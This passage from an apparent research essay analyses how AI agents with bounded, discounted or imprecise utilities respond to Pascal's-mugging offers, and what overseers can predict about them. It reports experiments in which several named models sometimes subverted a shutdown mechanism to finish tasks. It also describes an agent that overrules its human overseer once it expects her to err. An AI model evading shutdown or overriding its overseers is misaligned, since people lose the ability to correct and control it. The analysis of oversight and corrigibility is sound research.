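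The discounting agent's behaviour also changes abruptly at the threshold. It prefers a probability just above 10⁻⁹ of one happy day to a probability just below 10⁻⁹ of 10¹⁸ happy days. It would likewise accept a risk of 10¹⁸ bad days just below the threshold to avoid a risk of one bad day just above it. To predict these choices, an overseer has to know whether the agent's estimate is above or below the threshold, and measuring such small probabilities takes an enormous number of trials.

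*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must accept either this kind of sensitivity or a dependence on scale. The bounded agent depends on scale. With B at 10⁶, an agent choosing between k days for certain and a 90% chance of 2k days takes the gamble if k is below 4 million and the certain days if k is above, though the odds and the ratio of the prizes stay the same. Wilkinson considers this absurd for moral value, because a theory of value usually has no natural unit or zero point. But a designer has to choose both for an artificial agent anyway, and an overseer can look them up, so scale dependence is the smaller problem for prediction.

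Imprecise probabilities don't remove the sensitivity. Wilkinson points out that an agent whose range of probabilities spans the cut-off will be either indifferent between very different options or unable to rank them. Even a trustworthy estimate can be too imprecise to settle a choice. Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, imagines a reliable expert who says a donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. If the expert's margin of error is 1 in 100 quadrillion, the expected number of lives saved is anywhere between 0.25 and 2.25, so a donor who could instead save one life for certain can't tell which option is better.

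Kowalczyk also argues that, in a rescue, a small chance of saving many people can be better than saving a few for certain. This is a claim about which option is best, not about what anyone ought to do. Suppose a rescue boat can head for a small island with one person on it, which it is certain to reach, or a large island with four people, which it has a one-in-three chance of reaching. When nobody knows who is on which island, each of the five people has a 3 in 15 chance of survival if the boat heads for the small island and a 4 in 15 chance if it heads for the large one, so the large island is better for everyone. Kowalczyk argues that learning the names shouldn't change the answer, because it doesn't matter who is saved. The reasoning works for any numbers, so it also favours a one-in-ten-billion chance of saving a large enough population, a chance the discounting agent would ignore. This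 is a serious objection to discounting in an agent that organises rescues, but a much weaker one if the agent's choices affect only itself.

The leverage penalty leaves utility unbounded, so an agent that believed the devil's odds would accept every ticket. The penalty makes the agent doubt those odds by limiting its credence to k/N. Each time the prize grows tenfold, this limit becomes ten times smaller, so once the limit applies, a new ticket is worth no more than the old one. To predict what the agent will do, an overseer needs to know what evidence would convince it of the odds.

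If every probability function in a credal set assigns the odds the devil states, Gamma-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility all give the same answers as plain maximising, and the agent is reckless. If the functions assign different probabilities to his honesty, the lowest one matters. Kowalczyk considers agents that prefer an option only when it is better under every function. The argument for taking long shots still applies to these agents if the lowest probability of success stays above some fixed positive number. If that probability can be arbitrarily close to zero, the argument no longer applies, and the agent may refuse even the first trade because no number of years makes the devil's ticket better under every function.

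### What the agent already has

Wilkinson adapts an objection from population ethics to show that a bounded agent's cut-off can depend on facts that seem irrelevant to its choices. Suppose the agent cares about everyone's happiness, including that of people in ancient Egypt. It can't change their lives, but their happiness affects how close the total is to the ceiling, and so how the agent values further gains. The agent might therefore have to research ancient Egypt before deciding how to respond to a mugger.

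Very few utility functions avoid this. Adding b days to every outcome leaves all of the agent's choices unchanged only if

u(x + b) = r × u(x) + s

where r is positive, and r and s may depend on b but not on x. The slope of u at x + b is then r times its slope at x, for every x. For a smooth function, this means that the slope is either constant or changes exponentially, so u itself is either linear or exponential. A linear function has no bounds. The exponential function B(1 − e^(−x/B)) has a ceiling and no floor, and its mirror image, B(e^(x/B) − 1), has a floor and no ceiling. An agent with both bounds must therefore be affected by what it already has.

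For u(x) = Bx/(B + |x|), suppose the agent already has w happy days for certain. Giving up c more days lowers its utility by about c × B²/(B + w)². The most that any promise can add is B²/(B + w). Dividing the first by the second gives a break-even probability of

p* ≈ c / (B + w)

An agent with no happy days so far breaks even at a probability of c/B. With 9B happy days, it breaks even at c/(10B), a tenth of that, because the value of each day it gives up has fallen by a larger factor than the amount it can still gain. The effect is larger for threats, because the agent now has more to lose. The table shows both effects for an agent with B = 10⁶ that gives up 1 day by paying.

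| What the agent already has | Break-even probability for a promise | Break-even probability for a threat |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 9 million happy days | 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 9 million bad days | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ |

All of these are far above the 10⁻¹⁶ in the test case. But an agent with about 7 × 10¹⁰ happy days in its past would give in to the threat even at that credence. If the agent counts the days of all eight billion people, and they are all happy, it reaches this total in nine days. Raising B to 10¹² delays the change by only about 24 years. An overseer could see the agent refuse the threat and later see it pay, though nothing about the mugger had changed.

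Beckstead and Thomas describe a more extreme case. Suppose n people exist in a distant galaxy with probability p, whatever the agent does. The agent's first option is to create a vast number of people here if the distant people exist. Its second is to create n people here in a different situation, which has probability p/10¹² and in which the distant people don't exist. With B at a million lives, the agent chooses the second option once n exceeds 10¹⁸, even if the first would create a trillion times as many people.

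The background makes almost no difference to everyday decisions, which partly answers this objection. Near any given total, the curve is almost straight, so the value of every small gain and loss shrinks by the same factor and their ranking stays the same. The background affects only gambles with stakes comparable to B + w, which include muggings. Some dependence on the background is also reasonable. Wilkinson accepts that a hundredth apple may be worth less than the first, and an agent that shops for a household should consider what the household already has.

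For an agent with a limited task, the designer can count only what the agent itself brings about from a fixed date onward. An overseer can then read the total from the agent's records and calculate the cut-off. The date has to stay fixed, because an agent that keeps resetting its count stops following its plans. This solution suits an agent that is meant to value everyone's welfare less well, because the agent would treat the same benefit differently depending on who had provided the earlier ones.

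Uncertainty about the past can even lead a bounded agent to bet on an unlikely outcome. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians report an equally good past but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible one. Suppose total happiness is 999B if the histories are true and zero if they are false, and the chance that they are false is 1 in 1,000. An extra day is worth a million times more to the agent if the histories are false. The agent therefore prefers a plan that provides one extra day only if the histories are false to one that provides 100 extra days only if they are true.

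A sure background has no effect on plain maximisers, agents with a leverage penalty, or agents that trim the tails. It also has no effect under maximality or E-admissibility, because these rules compare the options under one function at a time. But an uncertain background can change a Gamma-maximin agent's choice. Suppose that under one function the agent has no days and the mugger has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest, while under the other the agent has 1,000 days and the mugger has no chance of being honest. Refusing is worth 0 days under the first function and 1,000 under the second, while paying is worth 99 and 999. Paying has the better worst case, so the agent pays. If it had known how many days it had, it would have refused.

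### When uncertainty makes a long shot compulsory

One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. A ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. Almost every decision theory forbids choosing a dominated option. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) proposes that this is the only kind of choice rationality forbids.

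This seems far too permissive, since it would allow someone to choose a 51% chance of saving 10 lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000. But Tarsney points out that an agent concerned with the total value in the world is very unsure how much value exists independently of its choice. Adding this background uncertainty to both options can make one dominate the other when it didn't before.

To see how, suppose the background follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and tails that shrink exponentially on both sides. Let ρ be its average distance from the centre. Compare c days for certain with a probability p of N days. The gamble has to match the sure option at every level of total value. Very low levels are the hardest, because the agent reaches them unless the background is terrible, and a few sure days help most there. The gamble dominates if

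p × (1 − e^(−N/ρ)) ≥ 1 − e^(−c/ρ)

The table uses this condition to compare three gambles with 1 day for certain.

| Gamble | Expected value, in days | Background spread (ρ) at which it becomes compulsory, in days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 chance of 3 days | 1.5 | about 2.1 |
| 1 in a million chance of 100 million days | 100 | about a million |
| 10⁻¹⁶ chance of 10¹⁸ days | 100 | about 10¹⁶ |

A little background uncertainty is enough to require the ordinary gamble. The mugger's offer is optional until the uncertainty is enormous, although its expected value is as high as that of the one-in-a-million gamble. Tarsney wants this result because he thinks most people regard extreme long shots as optional, not irrational. It lets an agent refuse the mugger without a threshold or a bound, but it also lets the agent pay, so an overseer can't predict its choice from the rule alone.

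When the background spread exceeds 10¹⁶ days, the agent has to pay. So does any other agent that respects stochastic dominance over total value, including the bounded agent and agents that trim the tails. An agent that cares only about one person's life will never be that uncertain, since 10¹⁶ days is 27 trillion years, but one that cares about all the happiness in the universe might be. Wilkinson reports Tarsney's view that such agents must often accept gambles with a success probability of one in a billion, and probably much lower.

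Wilkinson then imagines that the uncertainty concerns the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists still have a lot to learn. An agent that trims the tails from its total has to pay the mugger while it doesn't know how happy people there were, even though it can foresee that years of research would make it refuse, whatever it discovered. An overseer would see the agent's answer to the mugger change when an unrelated study ended.

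Wilkinson concludes that accepting fanaticism is better than accepting any of these consequences. A designer who followed this conclusion would build an agent that pays muggers. Most agents have tasks narrow enough to avoid uncertainty about ancient civilisations. An agent could also apply its rule to the changes it makes instead of to the total, but it would then sometimes choose a dominated option.

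### Completing a permissive rule

Maximality and E-admissibility also leave the overseer without a prediction in the test case, because they permit both paying and refusing. Tarsney thinks rationality may not require either choice. He shows that an agent can't reasonably refuse every long shot, and suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should allow for incomplete preferences, which neither favour nor oppose such gambles. This view is plausible for people, but a program still has to select an action.

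The simplest addition is a default of keeping things as they are unless a change is better under every probability function in the agent's set. With credences from 0 to 10⁻¹⁶, an agent with this default refuses both the promise and the threat, which a Gamma-maximin agent with the same set couldn't do. An overseer can easily predict what the agent with the default will do, because it acts on the lower probability in both cases.

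However, it neglects real dangers. Suppose a disaster would mean losing a billion days, its chance lies somewhere between zero and one in a million, and preventing it takes 1 day. The expected loss could be as high as 1,000 days, but the agent does nothing because the risk is zero under one of its probability functions. A mugger can also exploit the rule by making payment the default. If the agent already has a standing order to pay him, cancelling isn't better under every function, so the payments continue.

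Alternatively, the agent could choose at random. If it flipped a fair coin, it would pay about half of all muggers, and a mugger who repeated his offer ten times would have less than a one in a thousand chance of leaving with nothing. An overseer could predict how often the agent pays, but not what it will do next. A language model's randomness depends partly on its temperature setting. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains that a model samples each token (a word or piece of a word) from a probability distribution, which the temperature setting makes narrower or wider. At a temperature of zero, the model always selects the most likely token. This makes its choices more repeatable, but the overseer still has to find out which choice the model favours.

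### Asking a human

The agent could also leave a decision to a person when its rule doesn't settle it. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study a game in which a robot tries to do what a human wants but has to learn her preferences from her choices. It can act immediately, do nothing, or defer to her. They prove that the robot always stays under her supervision if she is fully rational. If she sometimes makes mistakes, it stays under her supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what she wants.

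Benavoli and colleagues want the robot's model of a person to allow for incomplete preferences, meaning that she can't rank some options. Their reason is that people who rate a chatbot's answers usually have to pick one of two, even when they can't compare them. A rater may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. Her choices then look irrational to the robot, so it has less reason to defer to her.

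This is a good reason to let people say that they can't choose, but it doesn't show that an agent needs incomplete preferences of its own in order to defer. Suppose an agent with a single credence thinks the human is equally likely to value the mugger's offer at +99 days or, if she considers such promises worthless, at −1 day. Paying without asking her is worth ½ × 99 − ½ × 1 = 49 days. The agent will ask her instead, because she will refuse if she thinks the offer is bad, which makes asking worth ½ × 99 = 49.5 days.

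However, the agent stops deferring to her and pays without asking if it expects her to give the wrong answer more than 1% of the time. If the mugger raises his promise to 10²⁰ days, it will overrule her at an error rate of 0.01%. An agent with incomplete preferences avoids this if it is instructed to ask whenever it can't rank its options. If its lowest credence is zero, a bigger promise never makes paying better under every one of its credence functions, so it keeps asking.

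This agent's predictability comes mostly from the instruction to ask its overseer. Maximality may permit paying, refusing and asking alike, so the designer has to require asking separately and specify what the agent does if nobody answers. A mugger could trigger as many queries as he liked by promising more than 10¹⁶ days, and he could set deadlines too short for a reply. When the overseer does answer, the agent's choice is perfectly predictable, though she is unlikely to judge the mugger's honesty better than the agent does.

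Benavoli and colleagues also propose giving shutdown instructions absolute priority over an agent's tasks, so that no gain on a task could justify evading shutdown. They cite experiments in which models including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish their work. An agent with this priority would refuse to disable its off switch, however many happy days it was offered in return.

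Giving shutdown priority could make other muggings easier. Suppose the agent ranks its options first by the probability that shutdown will work, and considers its tasks only to break ties. If a mugger threatens to sabotage the off switch unless the agent pays, even a credence of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ in the threat outweighs everything the agent could achieve in its tasks, just as a tiny chance of an infinite prize outweighs every finite one. A designer could prevent this by forbidding the agent to interfere with its own shutdown, rather than giving it the goal of making shutdown as probable as possible.

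### How language models respond to long shots

There seems to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 that tests a language model's response to a mugger's offer, with its tiny probability and enormous stakes. The closest is the St. Petersburg experiment by Huang and colleagues. In the shortened game, most models bid the exact expected value. In another version, with 100 plays and a $100 cap, about half of the 28 models bid the full $100. Stating a model's wealth often had little or no consistent effect on its bid. When asked to answer like a human, models often bid less, but most of these patterns remained.

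The mugger's offer resembles the shortened game more than the original, since its probabilities and payoffs are finite and easy to multiply. If models treated it the same way, many of them would calculate an expected value of +99 days and pay. They might instead recognise the thought experiment and refuse, or reject the stated probability.

Two other recent papers offer methods for a direct test. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) changes the wording, layout and tone of a gamble while keeping its odds the same. Its example, an even chance of 20 tokens against a sure 10, is very far from a mugging, but the same variations would show whether a model's refusal depends on phrasing. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses prompts that ask a model for both the probability of an event and a decision about a bet on it. With a mugger's offer, this would help distinguish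 a model that refuses because its credence is very low from one that refuses despite a credence high enough to justify paying.

A test with imaginary rewards might still be misleading. *Do Language Models Mix?* notes that people become more risk-averse as real payoffs increase, but not as hypothetical ones do. It is unclear which pattern a language model follows, so its answer about 10¹⁸ imaginary days may be a poor guide to what it would do with real resources.
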